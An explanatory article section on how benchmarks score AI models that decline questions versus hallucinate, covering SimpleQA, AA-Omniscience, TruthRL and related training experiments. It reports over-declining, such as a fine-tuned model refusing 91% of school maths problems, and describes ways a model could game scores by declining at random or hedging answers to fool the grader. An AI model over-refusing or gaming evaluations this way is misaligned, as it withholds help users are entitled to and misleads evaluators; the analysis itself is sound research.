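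Under this score, a model that attempts fewer than half the questions gains from any additional answer, even one that is certain to be wrong. If GPT-5-mini replaced 13.2 percentage points of its "I don't know" replies with errors, its score would rise from 39.3% to 41.0%. By contrast, o4-mini would gain by declining any question on which it is less than about 95% sure, a higher threshold than a penalty of 9 per wrong answer would set. A model that declines half the questions and gets the rest wrong scores 25%, which is higher than o4-mini's score.

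Discouraging models from declining questions does have a use. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small model from Meta, on arithmetic questions to answer what it knew and decline the rest. The fine-tuned model then declined about 80% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The unmodified model, run without added instructions, declined under 2%.

| Llama 2-Chat 7B on GSM8K | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when attempted | Net score | Reliability (Xu and colleagues) |
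|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.6% | 73.8% | 25.0% | −49.2 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuned to decline | 4.7% | 15.5% | 23.2% | −10.8 | 20.8% |

The fine-tuned version gave four-fifths fewer correct answers, and the answers it still gave were no more accurate than before. Its net score nonetheless improved by 38 points. Its score on the reliability formula got worse, and someone who wanted help with word problems would probably also consider it worse.

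Xu and colleagues also define a version that replaces the attempt rate with a fixed weight, α. The score is accuracy plus α times the share of questions declined, so each declined question earns a fraction of a point. With α at 0.75, it ranks models exactly as a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer does. This version avoids the odd incentives that the original creates below a 50% attempt rate, but someone has to choose α.

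### A score for whether the model declines the right questions

None of these scores checks directly whether the questions a model declined were ones it would have got wrong. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, do this by comparing a model before and after training. They treat the questions that the earlier version answered correctly as known, and they compute two rates:

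- Prudence is the share declined among the questions that the earlier version failed to answer correctly and the later version still doesn't get right.
- Over-conservativeness is the share of known questions that the later version declines. It is a measure of over-declining.

The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. After training, it declines 45 of the 60 it used to get wrong and 10 of the 40 it used to get right, and its other answers stay the same. Its prudence is 75%, its over-conservativeness is 25%, and its honesty score is 75%.

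The honesty score would be 50% if the later version declined everything, because prudence and over-conservativeness would both be 100%. It would also be 50% if the later version kept answering everything, since both would then be zero. Declining at random, at any rate, gives about 50% too. A model can score above 50% by declining a larger share of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right.

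However, computing the score requires results for each question from two versions of one model. The totals for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini aren't enough, and the comparison would have to treat one of them as the other's starting point.

The score also depends heavily on how the earlier version behaved. If that version declined a question it could have answered, the question counts as unknown, and the later version's prudence score rises if it declines too. A lucky guess by the earlier version has the opposite effect, because the question then counts as known. If training makes the model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right, the honesty score doesn't fall. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to lost ability rather than dishonesty and report accuracy separately to catch them.

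### Ways to game each score

The next table applies five scores to some deliberately unhelpful behaviour on SimpleQA. The second row describes a hypothetical o4-mini that declines questions at random so that it answers only 36.8% of them, the same share as GPT-5-mini. This hypothetical model would get 7.8% of all questions right and 29.0% wrong. The reliability column uses the formula from Xu and colleagues.

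| Behaviour | Accuracy when attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score | F-score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini as tested | 21.1% | 96.7% | −56.2 | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| o4-mini declining at random | 21.1% | 31.5% | −21.2 | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| Half wrong, half declined | 0% | 50% | −50 | 0% | 25% |
| One correct answer, the rest declined | 100% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Everything declined | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

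A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested for the launch of AA-Omniscience, since all but three were wrong more often than right. They consider the problem rare in practice. The lowest attempt rate they saw was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

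Larger penalties favor declining even more. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with the scoring stated in the prompt. With scoring equivalent to L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that declined all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues read this as evidence of overconfidence, which is fair, because the models could have declined more under the stated scoring. But it also means that ranking first under such a penalty doesn't prove that a model can answer any of the questions.

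Random declining is harder to spot than declining every question. It would raise o4-mini's net score by 35 points without making the model any better at identifying questions it would get wrong. GPT-5-mini leads o4-mini by 51.4 points on net score, so about two-thirds of that lead could come simply from answering less. The same is true of about nine-tenths of its lead on hallucination rate. The rest of each lead arises because GPT-5-mini's answers were right twice as often as o4-mini's. It may have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong, had more factual knowledge, or both.

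Declining questions at random does not, on average, change a model's accuracy when attempted, but a model can score 100% on this measure by answering only one easy question. Neither tactic raises the F-score, but a weak model can raise it by guessing even when its answers are likely to be wrong.

A model can also exploit the grader by answering imprecisely. In one example from the SimpleQA grading instructions, the question is how many citations a well-known paper has, and the reference answer is 120k. "100k" is graded as wrong, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, as if the model had declined, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. On AA-Omniscience, a partly correct answer neither raises nor lowers the net score, so a model that is unsure of the last digit can round the number to avoid the penalty.

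Yang and colleagues count a reply as declined if it contains a phrase such as "I'm not able to". A reply with such a phrase followed by a false statement would therefore raise the model's prudence score. If the statement were true, the reply would still count as correct in their accuracy figure.

There is no evidence that developers have used these tricks on purpose, but the tricks could arise by accident if developers repeatedly kept whichever version of a model scored best.

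### Choosing a penalty

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and it is compatible with any penalty above zero for wrong answers. Among the five models from 2024, o1-preview comes first at L = 1 and Claude 3 Sonnet at L = 3, and the Model Spec gives no reason to prefer either result.

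The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake does, and Wei and colleagues concede that any particular value is "somewhat arbitrary". Using a net score assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. Kalai and colleagues think this assumption doesn't suit every use, though it is arguably better than having no penalty for errors.

A benchmark that serves many kinds of user can publish scores at several penalties for wrong answers instead of choosing one. Kalai and colleagues use 0, 1, 3 and 9. If one model leads at all of them, users don't need to agree on how heavily to penalize errors. If the lead changes, each user can choose a model by comparing their own penalty with the break-even penalty, at which the two models score the same.

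### Which score to report

Accuracy is the right score for estimating how much a model knows, provided that every model has to guess. Epoch AI adopted this approach for SimpleQA Verified on 27 August 2026. It now tells models that the task is a guessing game and that "there's no penalty for being wrong", wording it chose after trying nine instructions on twelve models. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The new instruction reduced the average share of questions declined from 15% to under 1%. This makes the scores easier to compare as measures of knowledge, but they don't measure how often a model makes things up when nobody has asked it to guess.

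Someone deciding how far to trust an answer a model has already given needs the model's accuracy when attempted and its attempt rate. If the cost of an error is known, as it may be for a company that handles insurance claims, the natural choice is a penalty score with L set to that cost. For a general ranking, net score is a reasonable default, although a ranking at several penalties is better. The F-score is useful for comparison with older SimpleQA results, but it is harder to recommend otherwise because its implicit penalty is small, varies between models and isn't shown in the published score.

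In research on whether training has taught a model to recognise what it doesn't know, prudence and over-conservativeness are more informative reported separately than averaged. For models that also give a confidence for each answer, Wen and colleagues list scores that don't depend on the confidence cutoff for answering. One is the largest share of questions the model can answer while keeping its accuracy on those answers above a chosen level. Another is its average error rate over all possible cutoffs. Both suit developers who plan to set the cutoff themselves.

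Wen and colleagues conclude that "no single metric captures all aspects of performance" and recommend reporting several. Any score should at least come with the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, plus partly correct ones if the test has them, and with the prompt that produced them. From the shares, a reader can work out every score in this section except the honesty score and those based on confidence, and can apply any penalty they like. A reader can't work out the shares from a single score. On SimpleQA, o1-preview and GPT-5-mini have similar net scores, −5.4 and −4.8, but o1-preview got 43% of the questions right and 48% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16% right, 21% wrong and declined the rest.

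## Experiments that change how often the same model declines

Two models that differ in how often they decline usually also differ in what they know. Changing how often a single model declines comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the model's knowledge stays much the same. Researchers have tried this with new instructions, checks on a finished model's answers, further training and changes inside the network.

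### Telling GPT-5-mini to guess

Kalai and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with an open rubric. They told the model with each question that only correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess. They did the same with o4-mini, which had declined only 2.6% of the questions without the rubric.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
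| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The share of questions GPT-5-mini answered rose by 61.7 percentage points, and the share it answered correctly rose by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the added answers were right, which is roughly 250 correct answers and 2,400 errors.

The instruction may have changed GPT-5-mini's answers to questions it would have answered anyway, by leading it to reason for longer or less carefully. If the model had got two points' worth of its old correct answers wrong, for example, nearly 13% of the added answers would have been right. The accuracy of o4-mini, which already answered almost everything, barely changed with the instruction, from 20.6% to 20.2%. So the instruction probably didn't change the quality of GPT-5-mini's existing answers much either, though the two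 models might react differently.

On these figures, declining reduced GPT-5-mini's correct answers by about a quarter and its errors by almost three-quarters. Declining questions it would have answered correctly is over-declining, although some of those answers would have been lucky guesses. Answering every question would be better only if the harm from an error were less than about a tenth of the value of a correct answer.

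The experiment also helps explain why GPT-5-mini's answers were right twice as often as o4-mini's when neither model was told the scoring. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini on accuracy by a margin of no more than two points that is unlikely to be due to chance. The models therefore seem to have about the same knowledge, and GPT-5-mini's earlier advantage came mostly from being better at choosing which questions to answer.

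### Declining when two answers disagree

A developer can also make a system decline more often without changing the model. Kalai and colleagues tested one way to do this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice, independently. It is then given the question and both answers, and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". The two answers should be more likely to differ when the model is guessing than when it has learned the fact.

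The published results give accuracy and net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting net score from accuracy gives the error share. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42% and its net score rose from 5 to 28, so its error share fell from 44% to 14%. Errors fell by 30 points and correct answers by 7, a ratio of about 4.3 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Error share | Errors avoided per correct answer lost |
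|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 | 28% → 9% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 | 44% → 14% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 | 47% → 15% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 | 30% → 20% | 3.3 |

The ratios are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals. They are least precise for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost only about 3 points of correct answers.

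The check did much better than declining at random. Without it, GPT-5 got a little under half of its answers wrong. Of the questions the check made it decline, GPT-5 would have answered about four-fifths incorrectly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures are 28% and about two-thirds. The check still caused a good deal of over-declining, since Gemini 3 Pro would have answered about a third of its declined questions correctly.

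The check can't catch an error that the model makes twice, which is presumably why GPT-5 still answered 14% of the questions wrongly. It also takes two answers and a comparison for every question. The code's notes, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, put the cost of the whole experiment at about $2,800. They also list GPT-5.2 where the *Nature* paper names GPT-5, so it's unclear which model produced the GPT-5 results.

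### What changes when the question states the scoring

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with open rubrics. When the question said that errors carried no penalty, the model compared its two answers and returned the better one instead of declining. With the check, accuracy rose from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and by one or two points for the other three models.

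An open rubric removes the loss of accuracy because the model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. With a closed rubric, the model has to give the same answers however they are scored, so each correct answer that the check withholds lowers accuracy. The result at zero penalty follows partly from the design, because the researchers replaced a procedure that declines with one that doesn't. But the check also raised all four scores when the rubric did penalise errors, so a developer would have a reason to adopt it at any of the penalties in the experiment.

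Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With L = 1 in the prompt, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5 also adjusted in the other direction. It declined about a third of SimpleQA questions when given only the question, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. Assuming it then answered nearly every question, about 27% of the added answers were right, three times the share for GPT-5-mini. The accuracy a model loses by declining therefore depends heavily on the model.

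All four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9 when they had no check. The rubric made answering worthwhile only when a model was at least 75% likely to be right at L = 3, or 90% at L = 9, and a score below zero means that a smaller share than that of the answers it gave were right. In all but one case, the models declined more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

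This is good evidence of overconfidence on SimpleQA, but it may not show equal overconfidence on other tests. SimpleQA includes only questions that an OpenAI model got wrong at least once in four attempts. A model whose confidence was accurate on ordinary questions could still be too confident on questions chosen this way.

A plain instruction to decline when the evidence is insufficient can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most of them with missing, conflicting or irrelevant supporting text. The instruction cut unsupported answers from 30% to zero for GPT-4o, from 38% to zero for GPT-4o-mini and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also each declined one of the ten answerable questions, which is too small a sample to show how often over-declining happens.

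Hintsanen also built a filter that compared repeated answers, answers to a reworded question and the supporting text. It withheld no answers to the ten answerable questions. But when two sources disagreed, it let through unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 70% of the time. The models had picked one source and kept using it, so their answers looked consistent.

### Training that rewards only correct answers

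Unlike instructions and filters, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often use this method to improve reasoning, scoring a correct answer 1 and anything else 0. This score measures only accuracy, so in theory training on it should make a model stop declining.

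Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained each of four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then measured how often the models declined questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a vital number missing.

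All four models declined less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The other three ended at 1% or lower on the same set. Any answer to an unanswerable problem is wrong, so declining fewer of them means making more errors. The experiment shows that ordinary training for correct answers is enough to cause this, even when the models are invited to decline.

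Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the model a point for declining those. The reward for the remaining problems stayed the same. The next table compares training with and without the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable maths | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school maths (GSM8K) | Accuracy, competition maths (AMC 2023) |
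|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable questions, including factual ones unlike anything in their extra training. Their accuracy fell a little on most tests of answerable maths, and it fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, average accuracy on these tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

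The models may have lost accuracy because they declined problems they could have answered, but the study doesn't report how many answerable problems they declined. Some previously correct answers may instead have become errors. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points on AMC 2023 although it had barely learned to decline maths problems. That test has only 40 questions, so part of the drop may be noise, even though the researchers averaged eight runs.

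The results on factual questions have a similar gap, because Shi and colleagues tested declining only on questions without an answer. A model that declined every factual question would score 100%, so a score of 99% can't rule out severe over-declining, although the researchers interpret the results as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Training may also have encouraged over-declining by rewarding "I don't know" on some problems that the model could have solved. A language model, o3-mini, wrote the unanswerable problems by changing existing ones, and the researchers judged about 13% of the changes in a sample to be faulty.

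### Training that separates wrong answers from declined ones

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two training rewards. Both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two-way reward also gave −1 for declining, while the three-way reward gave 0. The three-way reward is therefore the net score used as a training signal.

The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model answers wrongly once and declines once. Under the two-way reward, both responses get −1, so training favors neither. If it instead answers correctly once and declines once, declining scores below average and becomes less likely. Under the three-way reward, declining scores higher than a wrong answer and lower than a correct one, so training can make declining more or less likely, depending on the question.

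The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table below shows averages over the four sets when the models had no retrieved documents. It also includes R-Tuning, an older method that uses example answers rather than rewards. For R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they trained the model to reply "I don't know" to that question.

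| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
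| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |

Models trained with the two-way reward almost never declined. They had the highest accuracy, but also made more errors than before training. With Llama, the three-way reward avoided about 7.5 errors for each correct answer lost relative to the two-way reward. With Qwen, it avoided nearly 6. Since the models, training questions and training method were the same, the reward probably caused the difference. This supports the claim that scoring by accuracy makes models guess, which Kalai and colleagues had made without a training experiment. It doesn't show how much commercial developers train their models this way.

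R-Tuning made Llama decline about as often as the three-way reward did, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than before, so it seems to have declined almost regardless of whether it would have been right. With the three-way reward, Llama gave nearly as many correct answers as before training and fewer than half as many wrong ones. Two versions of one model can therefore decline about equally often and still differ by 13 percentage points in the share of questions they answer wrongly.

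R-Tuning also caused the most striking case of over-declining. On GSM8K, the school maths test, the original model got 83% right and declined less than 1%. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91% and got 2.4% right. The version trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for declining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so if the reward for declining is r, answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above (1 + r)/2. Llama had retrieved documents in these runs, so the totals aren't comparable with those above.

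| Reward for declining | Worth answering above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from 0 to +0.5 encourages a model to give up answers that are between 50% and 75% likely to be right. The model gave up 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right, which is in line with the incentive. The paper describes this much declining as excessive, but whether it is depends on how serious an error is, as it does when scoring a benchmark.

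### Training the model or checking its answers

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports less success with reinforcement learning. The researchers used a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and each prompt stated how sure it had to be before answering. With a threshold of τ, a correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one scored −τ, and declining scored 0. This gives the same incentives as a penalty score with L = τ/(1 − τ). They trained the model on 504 trivia questions with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it on 2,000 new questions with thresholds of 65% and 85%.

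The researchers compared this training with two ways of filtering the original model's answers. For the confidence filter, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and converted the response into a probability, with a correction based on 500 other questions. For the learned selector, they further trained a copy of the model on 8,000 of the model's own answers, which they had labelled right or wrong. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds, and over three training runs for the methods that involve training.

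| Method, on TriviaQA | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 45.3% | 34.1% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, same penalty throughout | 46.3% | 31.9% | 14.4% | −0.027 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty matched to the prompt | 27.6% | 21.5% | 6.1% | +0.009 |
| Original model with confidence filter | 20.2% | 15.6% | 4.6% | +0.024 |
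| Original model with learned selector | 30.9% | 26.4% | 4.5% | +0.042 |

Reinforcement learning made the model decline far more often, but the model also lost many correct answers. The version trained with a penalty that matched the prompt avoided only about 1.2 errors for each correct answer it lost, and it scored barely above zero, the score for declining every question. The strict thresholds partly explain this, because they require a model to withhold many answers that are probably right. The differences among the four variants tested changed direction from one training run to the next, and the 99% interval for the effect of matching the penalty to the prompt included zero.

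Part of the difficulty may come from how the training compares responses. If the model answers a question in every sampled response, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount. Subtracting the group's average reward then cancels the change, so the model gets no signal to decline. A model that almost never declines may therefore be hard to train to decline with this method, unless something else first gets it to do so occasionally.

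The reward still mattered in an earlier phase of the project, which included Qwen3-14B and two models with about 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers compared a training reward that penalised errors with one that gave 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. On tests that penalised errors, the models trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the average score was +0.03 after training with the penalty and −0.13 after training without it.

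The learned selector gave the best result, letting through one and a half times as many answers as the confidence filter, while the share of questions answered wrongly barely changed. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the confidence filter had let through only two out of 2,000. Both methods chose from the same set of answers, so the gain came entirely from better selection. A system can therefore answer more questions without making more errors, provided it gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

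The selector generalized poorly to NQ-Open, a set of questions from a different source. It answered 9.5% of them, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Every method scored below zero on this set, so declining every question would have scored higher. The automatic grader had marked some valid answers wrong. After a partial review by a person, the selector's score rose but stayed below zero.

### Components that favour answering or declining

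Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network behind the choice between answering and declining. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. One set has no supporting text, and the other two supply text that may lack the answer.

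Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible first word. Nguyen and colleagues defined the commit-abstain margin as the highest score among words that begin an answer minus the highest score among words that begin a reply such as "I don't know". The models answered when the margin was positive and declined when it was negative 97.6% of the time.

They then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward block, the two main kinds of component in these networks. A gate can let a component's output through or shut it off, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The search had three steps:

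1. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From there, they added pressure to open every gate. If a component's gate stayed shut anyway, they classed the component as promoting declining.
3. Starting again from the result of step 1, they added pressure to shut every gate. If a component's gate stayed open anyway, they classed the component as promoting answering.

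Most gates followed the pressure, but in a typical model about 5% of the components opposed it. Those that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promote declining in later ones. On many unanswerable questions, the late push towards declining was too weak to reverse the margin, so the model answered.

The researchers tested these roles by amplifying each group of components up to threefold. The table gives averages over the ten models.

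| Change to the model | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify components that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify components that promote declining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduced one kind of mistake by roughly as much as it increased the other. Amplification changed how often the models answered, but made them hardly better at identifying which questions they should answer.

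Removing the components that promote declining made the models switch from declining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected. But removing those that promote answering also made the models answer more, and it made the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions much less clear. So besides promoting answers, these components seem to carry information about whether a question has an answer.

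Nguyen and colleagues made better use of that information by training a small classifier on the outputs of the components they had found and letting it decide when to decline. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and the share of answerable questions that were declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the test questions were answerable, as the averages imply, the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only to about 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from declining fewer answerable questions. A classifier trained on an equal number of other components did no better than the original margin.

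These results concern questions that have no answer, or none in the supplied text. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, the errors that SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience measure. A model might rely on other components when a question has an answer that the model never learned.

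## Comparisons across many models tested without tools

A model that rarely declines questions may give more wrong answers than another model because it guesses, lacks knowledge, or both. Comparisons across models are useful mainly when they help distinguish these causes.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose fields where people already use language models heavily and where precise facts matter. Together these fields account for 44% of US wages.

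An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the weak ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" was too vague, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because the question didn't test knowledge of Python. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, number or date.

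The models answer without tools. The prompt includes the topic, an instruction to give the answer without an explanation, and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. It doesn't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer is, so the rubric is somewhere between closed and open.

At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. The researchers chose it over three other models because its grades agreed best with human graders' grades. They tested each model on the questions only once because scores had barely changed across ten repeat runs on a sample of models.

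Most models answered most questions despite the instruction. Of the 36 models at launch, all but one attempted at least 65% of the questions.

### GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus at launch

The next table compares four of the launch models. GPT-5 ran at its "high" setting, which lets it reason for longer before answering. The accuracy figures and hallucination rates come from Jackson and colleagues, with the 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus taken from their launch announcement. The last three columns are calculated from those rounded figures.

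| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Correct ÷ (correct + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | 42% |

Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got about 3 more right than Claude 4.1 Opus and about 19 more wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of all the models, at 4.8, while GPT-5's works out to about −10.

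Claude 4.1 Opus would have matched GPT-5's accuracy by getting about one in ten of the questions in the "declined or partly correct" column right. When Kalai and colleagues told a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, to guess on SimpleQA, roughly 27% of the added answers were correct. So GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus may well have had similar knowledge, in which case most of the gap in wrong answers came from GPT-5's greater tendency to guess.

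Claude 4.5 Haiku is almost certainly the one model that attempted only 42% of the questions. It had the lowest hallucination rate and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5. But when it gave a clearly right or wrong answer, it was right only about as often as GPT-5. It could answer far fewer questions correctly, and it limited its wrong answers by declining. Its lower hallucination rate is therefore no reason to trust a given answer from it more than one from GPT-5.

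### Newer models that know more and still guess

By 24 April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, with 57% of questions right. Its net score was 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong and declined or got partly right only about 6%. Its hallucination rate must have been about 86%, slightly higher than GPT-5's.

Yet GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5. It declined less often, but it also answered enough additional questions correctly to reduce its errors. A model that almost never declines can therefore have a positive net score, and a rising hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that users see more false statements.

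GPT-5.5 could still have made fewer errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score in April, at 33, and its accuracy was at most 56%, the third-best figure on the leaderboard, so it answered at most about 23% of the questions wrongly. Its accuracy was close to GPT-5.5's or lower, but GPT-5.5 gave at least 14 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions, in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that no longer separate the best models, removed the 600 questions it had made public, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, now grades the answers, and the company warns against comparing scores directly with those from the first version.

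The table below shows three models as of 1 November 2026. Figures without a qualifier were published by Artificial Analysis, and those marked "about", "at most" or "at least" are calculated from these.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | about 69% | about 22% | about 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 54 | 11% | about 5% | about 37% |
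| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | at most 46 | 4% | about 2–4% | at least 50% |

Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. If c is the share it got right, then c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, so c = 0.59. The limits for Gemini 4 Argon follow because its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, and it gave between four and five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 76% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were right, compared with about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Claude Fable 5.1 would still be the better choice if a wrong answer cost less than about half of what a correct one is worth. (Like Claude Fable 5's, its score may include some answers from another model.)

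Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Gemini 4 Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the highest net score, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate, partly because it left at least half of the questions without a full answer. Argon's accuracy was at least ten points lower than Carbon's.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a ranking of models' overall ability. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, this one gives developers a reason to make a model decline. It may reward declining too much, since a program that declined every question would earn the full 5 points for its hallucination rate. A model that always gave a right or wrong answer would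 earn none of those points, so it would need an accuracy above 50% to outscore that program.

### Models that recognise equally many subjects

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on longer answers. Its program picks a random subject, such as a person, business or painting, from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million entries. It then asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The instructions tell the model to say it cannot answer if it doesn't know the subject well enough. Each model received ten rounds of 150 questions.

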